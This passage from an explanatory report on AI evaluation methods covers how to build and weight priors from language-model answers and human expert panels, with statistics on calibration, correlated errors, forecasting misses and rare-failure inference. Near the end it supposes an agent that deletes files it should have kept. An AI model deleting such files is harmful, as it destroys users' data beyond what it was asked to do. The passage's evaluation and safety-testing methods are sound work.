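| Random coefficients | Claude | +15.1% |

The first four rows compare the typical error with that of the best conventional prior. The last three compare a score for predicted probabilities with that of a vague prior. The diabetes result is too small to distinguish from no effect. The bad result on real California prices comes mostly from a few extreme houses. On test points within the range of the training data, Claude's prior did better than all the conventional ones. The gains also disappear quickly as data accumulate. On the New York sales, the advantage was 2.2% with 50 rows and was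 gone by 100.

Zou and Liu then fixed a rule for choosing more datasets before looking at any of them, which gave them 18 new problems. With 20 rows, Gemini's prior clearly beat the best conventional one on six of them, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It made little difference on eight and was worse on four, by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were synthetic datasets, and the descriptions given to the model didn't match how the data had been generated.

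These problems were all regressions on tables with four to ten named columns, not AI evaluations. People have written a great deal about their subjects, such as housing, concrete and air quality, and much less about how ambiguity affects a new agent. Most of the findings also rest on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite alone, because Claude supplied only three answers per problem on five of the first six problems, and a stronger model might do better.

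### Signs, zeros and sizes

To find out what information the models were using, Zou and Liu replaced the column names with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the descriptions. Claude then gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient. Gemini's means were zero or close to it. When the researchers told Gemini not to answer zero, it followed a fixed pattern, with a positive first coefficient and a negative second one, and the signs were right about half the time. The useful information therefore came from the names and descriptions. An evaluator can easily run the same control on her own prompt, and if the answers barely change, she has learned nothing about her agent from them.

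Names can also override descriptions. When the researchers kept the column names but shuffled the one-line descriptions on 28 problems, Gemini gave almost the same coefficients as before on 17 of them. On the New York data, where the columns had neutral names, Gemini's answers followed the descriptions in all 20 shuffles. The choice of name could matter for the agent, because "length" might mean the hours a person would need, the number of steps or the size of the prompt. An evaluator with a precise definition may do better to give the factor a neutral name, so that the model relies on the definition.

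Three further problems came from textbook formulas in physics and economics, such as the pressure drop along a pipe. The prompt described the setting but did not give the formula. Gemini gave every relevant factor a coefficient with the right sign but the wrong size, and gave every irrelevant factor a coefficient of exactly zero. With 20 rows of data, its prior beat a good conventional prior on two of the three problems, but the advantage was gone by 50 rows. The models' coefficient sizes were generally rough, and in one check 98% of the means were multiples of 0.05.

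As with Dawes's equal weights, correct signs and zeros can put tasks in a sensible order of difficulty but can't predict a success rate.

Language models get coefficient sizes wrong partly because they report marginal effects instead of partial ones, a mistake discussed earlier. On the California data with simulated prices, this confusion accounted for about 97% of the squared error in Gemini's coefficients. Telling the model how the factors were correlated and asking explicitly for each factor's effect with the others held fixed barely helped on the real California data. Converting the answers to partial effects mathematically made predictions worse on every problem where the researchers tried it.

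The evaluator can avoid this mistake by asking the language model directly for the success rate on long, ambiguous tasks with search tools, instead of adding up coefficients. Zou and Liu didn't test this kind of question, so the model's answer might be wrong in some other way.

### Why twenty answers count as one

A language model's answers tend to share the same errors, so asking it twenty times is not equivalent to consulting twenty independent experts. Zou and Liu found that the correlations between errors in different answers were mostly 0.92 to 0.99, whether the answers came from repeated draws, paraphrased prompts or different companies' models. For Claude and Gemini alone, the correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

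Errors this similar don't cancel out, so averaging 20 of Gemini's answers left the coefficients as far from the truth as a single answer did. Rephrasing the prompt didn't help much either. The researchers had a model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, collected three answers to each and averaged all 60. The average was closer to the truth than the original prompt's answer on the diabetes data, but further away on the New York sales and the simulated California data.

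The formula for correlated experts shows what this means for the agent. With a correlation of 0.95, twenty answers are worth

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.95) = 1.05

independent ones. If each answer amounts to a prior worth 20 graded outcomes, all of them together are worth 21. Multiplying the twenty priors as if they were independent would instead give a prior worth 400. After two successes in ten runs, the estimate would then be 59%, and the test would have moved it by a single point.

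The audit shows the same danger in real answers. On the diabetes data, the 90% intervals from the product of the priors contained 76% of the true coefficients with one answer and 10% with twenty. On the simulated California data, the share fell from 42% to zero. The moment-matched average showed no such decline.

The confusion between overall and separate effects explains some of the agreement between models. When Zou and Liu removed the part of the error due to this confusion on the simulated California data, the correlations between different models' errors fell from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78. It might therefore be worth using a second company's model as well, if the question is worded to prevent this confusion. However, the correlations stayed at 0.96 or above on the problem with random coefficients, where the models shared some other bias that Zou and Liu couldn't remove.

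### Stated ranges

A prior also needs a standard deviation, and here the models' answers were erratic. If a model's stated uncertainty were right, its 95% intervals would contain about 95% of the true coefficients. Zou and Liu found these shares:

| Problem | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| California housing, simulated prices | 88% | 50% |
| Diabetes progression | 100% | 90% |
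| Breast cancer diagnosis | 40% | 10% |
| Random coefficients | 67% | 50% |

Each problem has only six to ten coefficients, so the individual figures are rough, but an evaluator couldn't have known in advance which row of the table her problem would resemble. Hobor and colleagues (2026), whom Zou and Liu cite, ran a broader test and got worse results. They elicited 95% intervals from eleven language models, and the intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. People are often overconfident too, but few evaluators would accept a panel of experts whose intervals missed that often.

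Even with the best of those figures, a prior contains much less information than it appears to. If the errors are normally distributed, 95% intervals that contain the truth 44% of the time are about 3.4 times too narrow. The information in a prior is inversely proportional to the square of its width, so a prior that appears to be worth 20 outcomes is really worth fewer than two. With 9% coverage, the intervals are about 17 times too narrow and the prior is worth almost nothing.

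### Letting the data set the width

One response is to keep the model's means and ignore its standard deviations. Zou and Liu choose the width that makes the observed data most probable, which is empirical Bayes again, now centred on the model's guesses. When the factors are uncorrelated, the chosen variance has a simple form:

τ² = max(0, average of (zⱼ − mⱼ)² − sampling variance)

Here zⱼ is the estimate of coefficient j from the data, and mⱼ is the language model's estimate. If the two sets of estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the prior widens and has less influence. Otherwise, the prior's variance is zero and the prior alone determines the final estimates.

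On the problem with random coefficients, taking the width of Claude's prior from the data cut the prior's harm to about a quarter, measured against a vague prior with standard deviation 1. Measured against a vaguer prior, it no longer did any harm. But when the model's guesses are good, its own standard deviations can work better, and on three of the problems they gave errors 0.5% to 2.5% lower than the width taken from the data.

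If the factors are uncorrelated and there are at least five coefficients, the method is guaranteed to have a lower expected error than using no prior, whatever the true coefficients are. The agent's test provides only one number, the log-odds of success on one type of task, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Using the experts' mean of 0.40 and the normal approximation from earlier, the method gives 26% after two successes, 39% after three and 53% after four. After five, six or seven successes, it gives 60% each time, as if the prior were infinitely strong. Ten runs on one type of task are too few to set the prior's width this way.

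### A trust rule and a mixture

Zou and Liu also tested a rule that either accepts or rejects the language model's prior. The rule estimates the coefficients with a vague prior, then accepts the model's prior if its means are at least as close to those estimates as zero is. The alternative was a robust mixture of the model's prior and a vague one.

The researchers compared four policies on the new datasets: always using the vague prior, always using the language model's prior, always using the mixture, and following the trust rule. They scored each policy by its relative regret, the percentage by which its error exceeded that of the best policy for the same dataset and sample size. The trust rule's regret reached 13.9%, while the mixture's never exceeded 7.5% in 40 combinations of dataset and sample size.

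The rule failed in both directions. Its worst result came from rejecting a helpful prior in nearly every sample of a medical dataset. On the air quality data, it accepted a harmful prior every time, which made results 12.5% worse. Two columns in that data almost determine the target, so the true coefficients are large, and nearly any guess with the right signs looks closer to them than zero does. A mixture avoids some of this damage because it doesn't have to accept or reject the prior outright.

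The 7.5% is less reassuring than it sounds because the four policies did not include the best conventional priors. On one synthetic dataset, the mixture had zero regret because it did best of the four, yet the published figures imply that its error was roughly 9% larger than that of the best conventional prior. The mixture was also poor at detecting a bad prior in small samples. On the problem with random coefficients, it still gave the language model's prior a weight of about 0.54 after updating on the data.

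The mixture is again the better choice for the agent. The language model's prior gets a lower starting weight than a human panel's would, unless the model has a record of accurate predictions.

### Whether the priors do more than reduce noise

Any sensible prior makes estimates from a small sample more stable. A language model's prior would be more valuable if it also supplied information that the sample can't, such as which effects will still hold for a different population. Evaluators need this information when their data come from older agents or easier tasks than the ones they have to report on.

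Langseth and colleagues tested this on five datasets that they split by real differences, such as the region where patients lived or the group of patients a study had recruited. They fitted a regression to one part and predicted outcomes in the other. Their method adds a penalty for moving the coefficients β away from the language model's means μ:

penalty = ½ λ (β − μ)ᵀ P (β − μ)

The matrix P determines which coefficients are held more firmly, and λ sets the overall strength. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on some of the training data and checking it on the rest. The training data therefore determined the overall weight given to the language model's answers. When μ = 0 and all coefficients are held equally firmly, the method is ordinary ridge regression, the standard method the researchers compared it with.

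The priors improved predictions for the new population on four of the five datasets, reducing mean squared error by up to 7.9%. That maximum is equivalent to a reduction of about 4% in the typical size of an error, the measure used in Zou and Liu's comparisons. The average improvement was statistically clear in ten of 24 results. Comparisons with placebo priors, which had shuffled factors or randomly flipped signs, indicated that the benefit came from the specific content of the answers.

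On three datasets, however, the priors helped just as much on new cases from the original population, so they had improved the regression in general without correcting for the change. The language model's knowledge demonstrably helped with the move to a new population only on the one dataset with enough training data to remove that general benefit.

The choice of language model and prior often mattered more than having a prior at all. Cross-validation could rule out the worst candidates but couldn't identify the best, because the top candidates differed by less than the noise in cross-validation. An evaluator with ten runs has even less chance of telling which model's prior to use, so she should choose one before the test.

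### Human and simulated panels side by side

Murray and colleagues compared human experts' and a language model's answers to the same questions about AI risk. Nine experts had estimated how AI would change each factor in a ransomware attack on a small company. To simulate a panel, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity experts with different skills and had it answer as each of them.

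The researchers prompted the model with the baseline figure for the factor and asked it to break the benchmark task into steps and judge their difficulty. The model then made a first estimate, considered what its range implied, and gave a final answer. The researchers used a single round because showing the simulated experts the combined estimates and asking again, as with the human panel, had made little difference.

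The two panels agreed closely on probabilities. The simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies its factors. If three factors were each 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

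The agreement on probabilities is encouraging for evaluators, since a success rate is a probability. But nobody knows the true values, so both panels could be wrong in the same way. They also worked from the same baseline figures, and a probability that starts fairly high has little room to rise, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

The simulated experts disagreed less than the human ones did. Murray and colleagues suggest this could be real agreement or a lack of diversity among the personas. Given the shared errors Zou and Liu found in their audit, the second explanation seems more likely, and five personas of one model shouldn't count as five experts.

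The simulated panel sometimes predicted a smaller effect from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the prompt said that the AI could also solve all the easier ones. This looks like an error, but Murray and colleagues mention that the human panel saw all the tasks together, which may have pushed them towards steadily rising answers. The human panel's distributions for total risk had longer tails when the hypothetical AI was more capable. The simulated panel's distributions showed no clear pattern, even though nobody had yet observed the most capable AI in the questions.

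Narrow ranges also distorted the averages. For two of the other scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI would reduce the total risk. This was partly because they expected AI tools to hinder the attackers, and partly because they replaced baseline ranges that had a long upper tail with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Shortening that tail can lower the average even if the best guess stays the same. An evaluator should therefore compare the ranges as well as the best guesses before replacing a human prior with a simulated one.

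### Predicting experimental results

A more direct test is to have models predict results that researchers can then measure. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for changing machine-learning programs on eight tasks from past competitions. Language models had proposed and implemented the ideas, half of which were meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five current models then predicted each new score from the task, the existing program and its score, the idea, and the changed code. Excluding failed runs and unusable answers left 269 ideas.

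| Model | Right direction | Share of variance explained (R²) | Slope of predicted against actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

As in Zou and Liu's audit, the models were better at predicting the direction of effects than their size. Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variance on a task about toxic comments and 39% on one about dog breeds. Longer reasoning helped the three strongest models. The researchers found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas.

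To set a prior mean, an evaluator needs to know the average actual change for a given prediction. Dividing R² by the slope of predicted against actual change gives this as a fraction of the predicted change, which is 0.80 for Opus 5.5 and 0.62 for Kimi K3. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 10 points, the best estimate of the actual change was therefore about 8. Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that all the models underestimate large changes, but the slopes are low mainly because imperfect predictions miss some large changes. Scaling up the predictions to correct for underestimation would make them less accurate.

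These figures also give a rough estimate of how much a prediction could add to a small test. Suppose that success rates for comparable agents vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20 points. By the formula for the best prior strength, a prior centred on that average should count as 0.24/0.04, or six outcomes. If a model explained 49% of the variation, its errors would be about 14 points, and its prior should count as about 12 outcomes. A prior from a model as accurate as Kimi K3 would count as seven. Compared with using the average alone, the best model's prediction would therefore save about six runs of the agent, which is useful when each run costs hundreds of dollars rather than a few cents.

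This assumes that models predict agents' success rates as well as they predict the effects of changes to a program, which Bansal and colleagues didn't test. They also gave their models the full code and a starting score, while an evaluator may have little more than a description of the agent. The NeurIPS competition described earlier sets a task closer to the evaluator's, since its programs have to predict whether an AI system will answer particular benchmark items correctly.

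An evaluator can check a particular language model without waiting for such results, by having it predict the outcomes of fifty earlier tests. This would take a human panel months, but a model can do it in an afternoon. The tests' results should have been published after the model's training data ended, and each test should have enough runs to estimate the true success rate fairly accurately. The typical size of the model's errors then determines how strong the prior should be, regardless of the standard deviation the model gives.

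## Where expert judgement about AI systems goes wrong

An evaluator can check human experts the same way she checks a language model, by asking them about results she can look up. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, based the classical model, a method of combining experts' judgements, on this idea. Analysts have used it for questions about nuclear safety, volcanoes, food poisoning and ice sheets. These subjects are very different from AI evaluation, but Cooke's collection of studies is probably the best record of how well experts know the limits of their own knowledge.

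### Ranges that are too narrow

In these studies, each expert gives three figures for every unknown quantity: a best guess, and lower and upper limits that she is 90% sure contain the truth. Some of the quantities are calibration questions from her own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, cover 49 studies in which 530 experts faced 580 such questions. For about three quarters of the experts, a record as poor as theirs would have had a probability below 5% if their stated probabilities were right. Cooke's summary in the magazine *Resources* adds that some experts' 90% ranges had less than a 10% chance of containing the truth.

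An expert can fail this test because her ranges are too narrow or because her best guesses are consistently too high or too low. The test is fairly lenient. With ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time would fail for missing too often in about 35% of tests. A failure rate of three quarters therefore suggests that many experts were much further off.

If the panel in the example were this overconfident, its prior should get much less weight. If its 90% ranges contained the truth 70% of the time, and the errors were normally distributed, the ranges would be 1.6 times too narrow. The Beta(12, 8) prior should then count as about eight outcomes instead of 20. If the ranges contained the truth half the time, the prior should count as about three.

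None of these corrections suits every panel. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed roughly 5,000 of the 90% ranges in Cooke's collection and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, between experts and between questions.

Expertise doesn't necessarily reduce overconfidence. McKenzie (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared information technology professionals with students at the University of California, San Diego. Both groups gave ranges for facts about the IT industry and about the university. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which should have made them contain it more often, but they were also narrower. The two effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. An evaluator might therefore trust an expert's best guess more than a novice's but be equally sceptical of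 their ranges.

Practice can reduce overconfidence if people quickly find out whether they were right, but *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that such feedback is rare in everyday life. Evaluators can provide it more easily than volcanologists can, because they can grade an agent's runs within days and show the experts how accurate their predictions were.

### Choosing experts by their record

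The classical model gives more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions. An expert's weight depends on the product of her statistical accuracy (the probability described above) and a measure of how informative her ranges are. Anyone whose accuracy falls below a threshold gets no weight.

The early evidence that performance weights beat equal weights was weak. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that they did so in 44 of 45 studies, but criticises the researchers for scoring both methods with the same formula and questions they used to set the weights. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) used some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Colson and Cooke also review earlier attempts, which had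 mixed results. One found an advantage in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and another found no significant difference across 40 studies.

On questions that hadn't been used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies in the larger collection. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, not greater accuracy. The average accuracy score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. A World Health Organization study of foodborne disease shows the same trade-off. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports that performance weights had the better combined score in 62% of cases, but equal weights were slightly more accurate.

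Performance weighting also improves best guesses, though by less than the reported figure suggests. Cooke and colleagues report a 65% improvement over simply averaging the experts' best guesses, meaning that the simple average had errors 65% larger. Performance weighting therefore cut the typical error by 39%. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights already cut it by 32%, so the performance weights added only a little, and the researchers measured that gain on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

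Even the 32% may not carry over to success rates, because it comes from quantities that can range over several orders of magnitude, where a few very high guesses distort the average. For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their best guesses was 533, the median of the equally weighted distribution was 286, and the true number was 200. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so high guesses can distort their average less. And if the evaluator uses the mean of a linear pool, as in the example, the result is exactly the average of the experts' means.

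Performance weighting can also give very few experts most of the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine clinicians answered 14 calibration questions. Only two, both surgical residents, scored above 0.05, and together they received 93% of the weight. Depending on the patient, equal weights gave a 30-day risk of death between 20.7% and 62.7%, while performance weights gave 11.9% to 50.8%. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, leaving out three questions at a time could move an expert's weight from 0 to 1.

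Given this instability, the experts who scored better may just have been lucky with the questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If the differences between experts were luck, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in about two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

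However, even real differences between experts can be small. Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found less variation between experts than between questions or from chance, and concluded that screening experts with test questions may achieve little. An evaluator with records of ten or more earlier agent tests could try weighting experts by past performance, but should compare the result with equal weights before letting one or two people determine the prior.

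Agreement among experts is a poor substitute for a track record. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels with 698 experts and found that agreement didn't predict how well a panel performed. Experts whose ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions as their colleagues' tended to be more accurate than others on the panel when the panel was accurate overall, and less accurate when it wasn't. An evaluator can't tell from agreement alone which kind of panel she has.

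Cooke also provides a rough value for the correlation between experts, which an analyst of a single panel seldom knows. He recorded where the true answer fell within each expert's distribution, and these positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. With that correlation, five experts are worth about two independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than 2.6. Five priors worth 20 outcomes each would together be worth about 39 outcomes, rather than the 100 they would be worth if the experts were independent.

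### Wrong about the direction

In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, experts were wrong about whether a factor helped or hurt. An expert can give ranges that are too narrow without making this mistake.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, reports a trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut task time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Tasks where AI tools were allowed took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

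All three groups made the same error, so averaging their forecasts would not have helped. The developers did not correct it with experience, and after the study they still believed the tools had made them 20% faster. They had never done the same task both with and without AI, so they had no clear feedback to learn from.

In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools. Developers returning from the first study were an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and newly recruited developers were about 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR considered these results unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back tasks they wanted to use it for. As a result, the study probably missed some of the largest gains. The original forecasts may therefore have been wrong for early 2025 but closer to the truth a year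 later.

Experts have also been too pessimistic about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that its median expert had underestimated progress on benchmarks. The median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% on an earlier set of problems. The comparison is inexact because the sets differ, but the gap is large.

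No fixed adjustment would correct both errors. The forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was about 1.1 too low in log-odds. If an evaluator added 1.1 to the log-odds of every expert estimate, the prior mean in the example would rise from 60% to 82%, but the agent then succeeds in two of ten runs.

The two cases also concern different quantities. A benchmark score measures how well a model solves well-defined problems by itself, while METR measured how much AI helped skilled people with their usual work. Experts might tend to underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how much AI helps skilled people. Two cases are far too few to establish this, but they give good reason to judge experts only on past predictions of the same kind of quantity.

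### Knowledge of last year's systems

Experts learn how task length or ambiguity affects agents by watching the agents that exist at the time, so their estimates can be accurate for those agents but wrong for newer ones. If a newer agent keeps track of long tasks better, the length coefficient might be −0.4 instead of the experts' −1.0. With the other estimates unchanged, the success rate on the test tasks would then be 73% instead of 60%.

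*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives an idea of how quickly this kind of knowledge can go out of date. It tested how well models design machine-learning experiments, using eight research tasks, 20 models released since 2023 and 24 human experts. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill had little influence on the results. The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares the computing time a model needs to reach a given score with the time the best human attempt needed. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (interval 1.15 to 4.37).

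Until December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then, it has doubled about every three months (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). An expert who extrapolated the old trend over the next nine months would have expected the multiplier to grow by a factor of 1.6, but at the new rate it grows eightfold.

But the models' final scores, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, so an expert who extrapolated them would have done well. Whether a prior is out of date depends on what it predicts as well as how old it is. Even the new rate is uncertain, because there are only eight tasks and the trend changed recently.

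One way to allow for age is to let the discount weight from the power prior fall over time:

d = 2^(−age/h)

Here h is the half-life, the time after which the prior keeps half its weight. With a half-life of six months, an expert prior would have a weight of 0.5 after six months and 0.25 after a year. As calculated earlier, these weights lower the estimate from 47% to 40% and 35%, respectively.

A lower weight makes the prior less certain but doesn't change its mean. If agents are generally improving, an old prior is also too low, and the evaluator could shift it upwards. Suppose she believes log-odds on such tasks rise by 1.0 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A year-old prior then moves from 60% to 80%, and its variance grows from 0.2275 to 0.4775. By the same normal approximation as before, the estimate after the test becomes 55%, compared with 48% without the shift. The shift would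 make the estimate worse if this agent is no better than last year's.

Time-series forecasters have long given older data less weight, but nobody appears to have tested this kind of discounting on expert priors for AI systems, so any half-life is a guess. Asking the experts again about a new agent is usually better than discounting their old answers by formula.

### Tasks that are hard for people

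When experts have little experience with an agent, they may judge a task's difficulty by how hard it would be for a person. This works well for some kinds of task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR compared AI models' success rates with the time skilled people needed for the same tasks, most of which were in software. The logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates.

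That result supports a negative coefficient for length, but it is averaged over many models and comes from tasks with clear automatic scoring. The researchers also rated tasks for "messiness", such as unclear goals and changing conditions, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. An expert who considers only how long a task takes people would therefore tend to overrate an agent on the long, ambiguous tasks in the example.

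The match between people and models is poorer on exam questions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared how hard questions were for students with the difficulty judgements and performance of more than 20 language models, in subjects including medicine and mathematics. Larger models did not reliably match the students more closely. The models' difficulty judgements tended to be similar to one another but differed from the students' experience.

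Models can also fail at tasks that people find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models generally did worse on harder questions, but even the newer ones could not be trusted to answer the easiest questions without mistakes.

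An evaluator can allow for an imperfect match between human and machine difficulty by reducing the coefficient on human difficulty. If the two have a correlation of 0.5, a task that is one standard deviation harder than average for people is, on average, only half a standard deviation harder than average for the agent. The evaluator needs results from similar agents to estimate this correlation, because experts who judge tasks by how hard they are for people can't supply it.

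### Biological uplift

Expert judgement matters most where direct tests are slow, expensive or dangerous, as they are for measuring whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. Experts have misjudged part of this question. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. Most expected that AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical virology questions only after 2030. Test results suggested that a model had done so by April 2025.

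Answering questions about laboratory work differs from helping someone do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2% of the language-model group completed a core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. With so few successes, this difference is very weak evidence that either group did better.

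The researchers then pooled the results of the individual tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is an 85% chance that the models helped at all and a 13% chance that they at least doubled the success rate. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

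An expert who had predicted no effect and one who had predicted a doubling could both claim that the trial's result was compatible with their prediction. Although this was one of the largest studies of its kind, its data would barely favour one prior over the other. The participants also used models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for current systems.

Many uplift studies also use expert judgement as their outcome data. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical attacks with and without help from a model. Specialists who didn't know which group had written a plan then rated its accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The researchers found a confirmed, material improvement only for radiological threats.

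Hiding the groups from the graders prevents them from favouring one, but it doesn't test whether a highly rated plan would work. If graders and forecasters share a mistaken idea of what makes such work difficult, the grades will agree with the expert prior, and the check for prior-data conflict won't detect the mistake. Testing an expert prior therefore requires some outcomes that don't depend on the same experts' opinions.

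### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Small tests are even less able to correct experts about rare failures. Suppose the evaluator now wants to know how often an agent deletes files it should have kept. The experts think this happens about once in 1,000 runs, and their prior for the failure rate is Beta(1, 999). She runs the agent 30 times and sees no failures.

The posterior is Beta(1, 1029), with a mean of 0.097%, down from 0.100% under the prior. The probability of 30 clean runs under the prior was already 97%. But a system that fails 5% of the time would also produce 30 clean runs about 21% of the time. The prior rules out such a system almost completely, and the test provides little evidence on whether that is correct. Without the experts' prior, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

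One failed run would have triggered the conflict check, because the prior probability of one or more failures was 2.9%. Even then, the estimate would have risen only to 0.19%.

The robust mixture recommended for the earlier example offers little protection here. If the evaluator gives the expert prior a weight of 0.80 and a uniform prior 0.20, 30 clean runs raise the expert prior's weight to 0.99 and leave a probability of less than 0.2% that the failure rate is above 5%. The expert prior gains this weight because the uniform prior puts most of its probability on high failure rates, and so gives 30 clean runs a probability of only 3%. The clean runs rule out an agent that fails half the time, but in the mixture they also count as strong support for the experts' claim of one failure in 1,000.

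Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed conservative Bayesian inference for safety-critical software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The evaluator uses only a statement the experts are prepared to defend, rather than a full prior distribution. For example, they might be 95% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.3%, which is also true of Beta(1, 999). She then considers every prior consistent with that statement and reports the least favourable conclusion.

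Let θ be the experts' confidence that the failure rate is at most ε. After n clean runs, the lowest possible probability that the rate is at most some higher limit b is

θ(1−ε)ⁿ / [θ(1−ε)ⁿ + (1−θ)(1−b)ⁿ]

The least favourable prior puts the experts' 95% probability exactly at a failure rate of ε, where clean runs are less likely than at any lower rate. It puts the remaining 5% just above the limit b, where clean runs are more likely than at any higher rate.

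| Conclusion after 30 clean runs | Full prior, Beta(1, 999) | Least favourable prior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the failure rate is above 5% | practically zero | 1.2% |
| Probability that it is above 1% | 0.003% | 4.1% |
| Expected failure rate | 0.10% | 0.36% |

An evaluator using the least favourable prior would need 235 clean runs to be 99% sure that the failure rate is at most 1%, whereas one using the full prior would be that sure before the first run. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the Beta distribution, which the experts may never have thought about.

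One objection to the method is that nobody believes the least favourable prior. It puts all the probability on two exact failure rates, which change with the question the evaluator asks, so the results in the last column don't describe one person's consistent beliefs. Another problem is that more data can stop helping. However many clean runs the evaluator collects, the lowest possible probability that the failure rate is at most 0.3% stays at 95%, because the remaining 5% could always be just above that limit. To raise that minimum, the evaluator needs a further judgement from the experts, for instance that there is a real chance the agent never makes this mistake.

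The experts have to justify only one number, their 95%, but the answer still depends on it, and experts are often overconfident. If they should have said 80%, the probability of a failure rate above 5% could be as high as 5.5% after the test.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that this assumption can make the conclusions far too optimistic, and extend the method to include doubt about independence. Suppose the agent's 30 runs were three attempts at each of ten tasks, with a correlation of 0.9 between attempts at the same task. In the beta-binomial model, an agent that fails 5% of the time would then have about a 55% chance of no failures, compared with 21% if the runs were independent.

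### Where experts beat no information

Expert opinions can still be useful despite these failures. The IT professionals in McKenzie's study gave more accurate best guesses than the students, even though their ranges were no more reliable.

Experts can also predict the results of experiments. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academics to forecast how 15 different incentives would affect the effort people put into a simple online task. The average forecasts correlated at 0.77 with the actual results and were more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank were no more accurate.

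A panel that predicted agents' success rates this well could save the evaluator about nine runs. Suppose again that comparable agents vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20 points, so that a prior based on the average alone should count as six outcomes. Forecasts with a correlation of 0.77, rescaled to correct any general tendency to guess too high or too low, would leave an error of about 13 points. A prior based on those forecasts should count as about 15 outcomes, roughly nine more than the prior based on the average alone.

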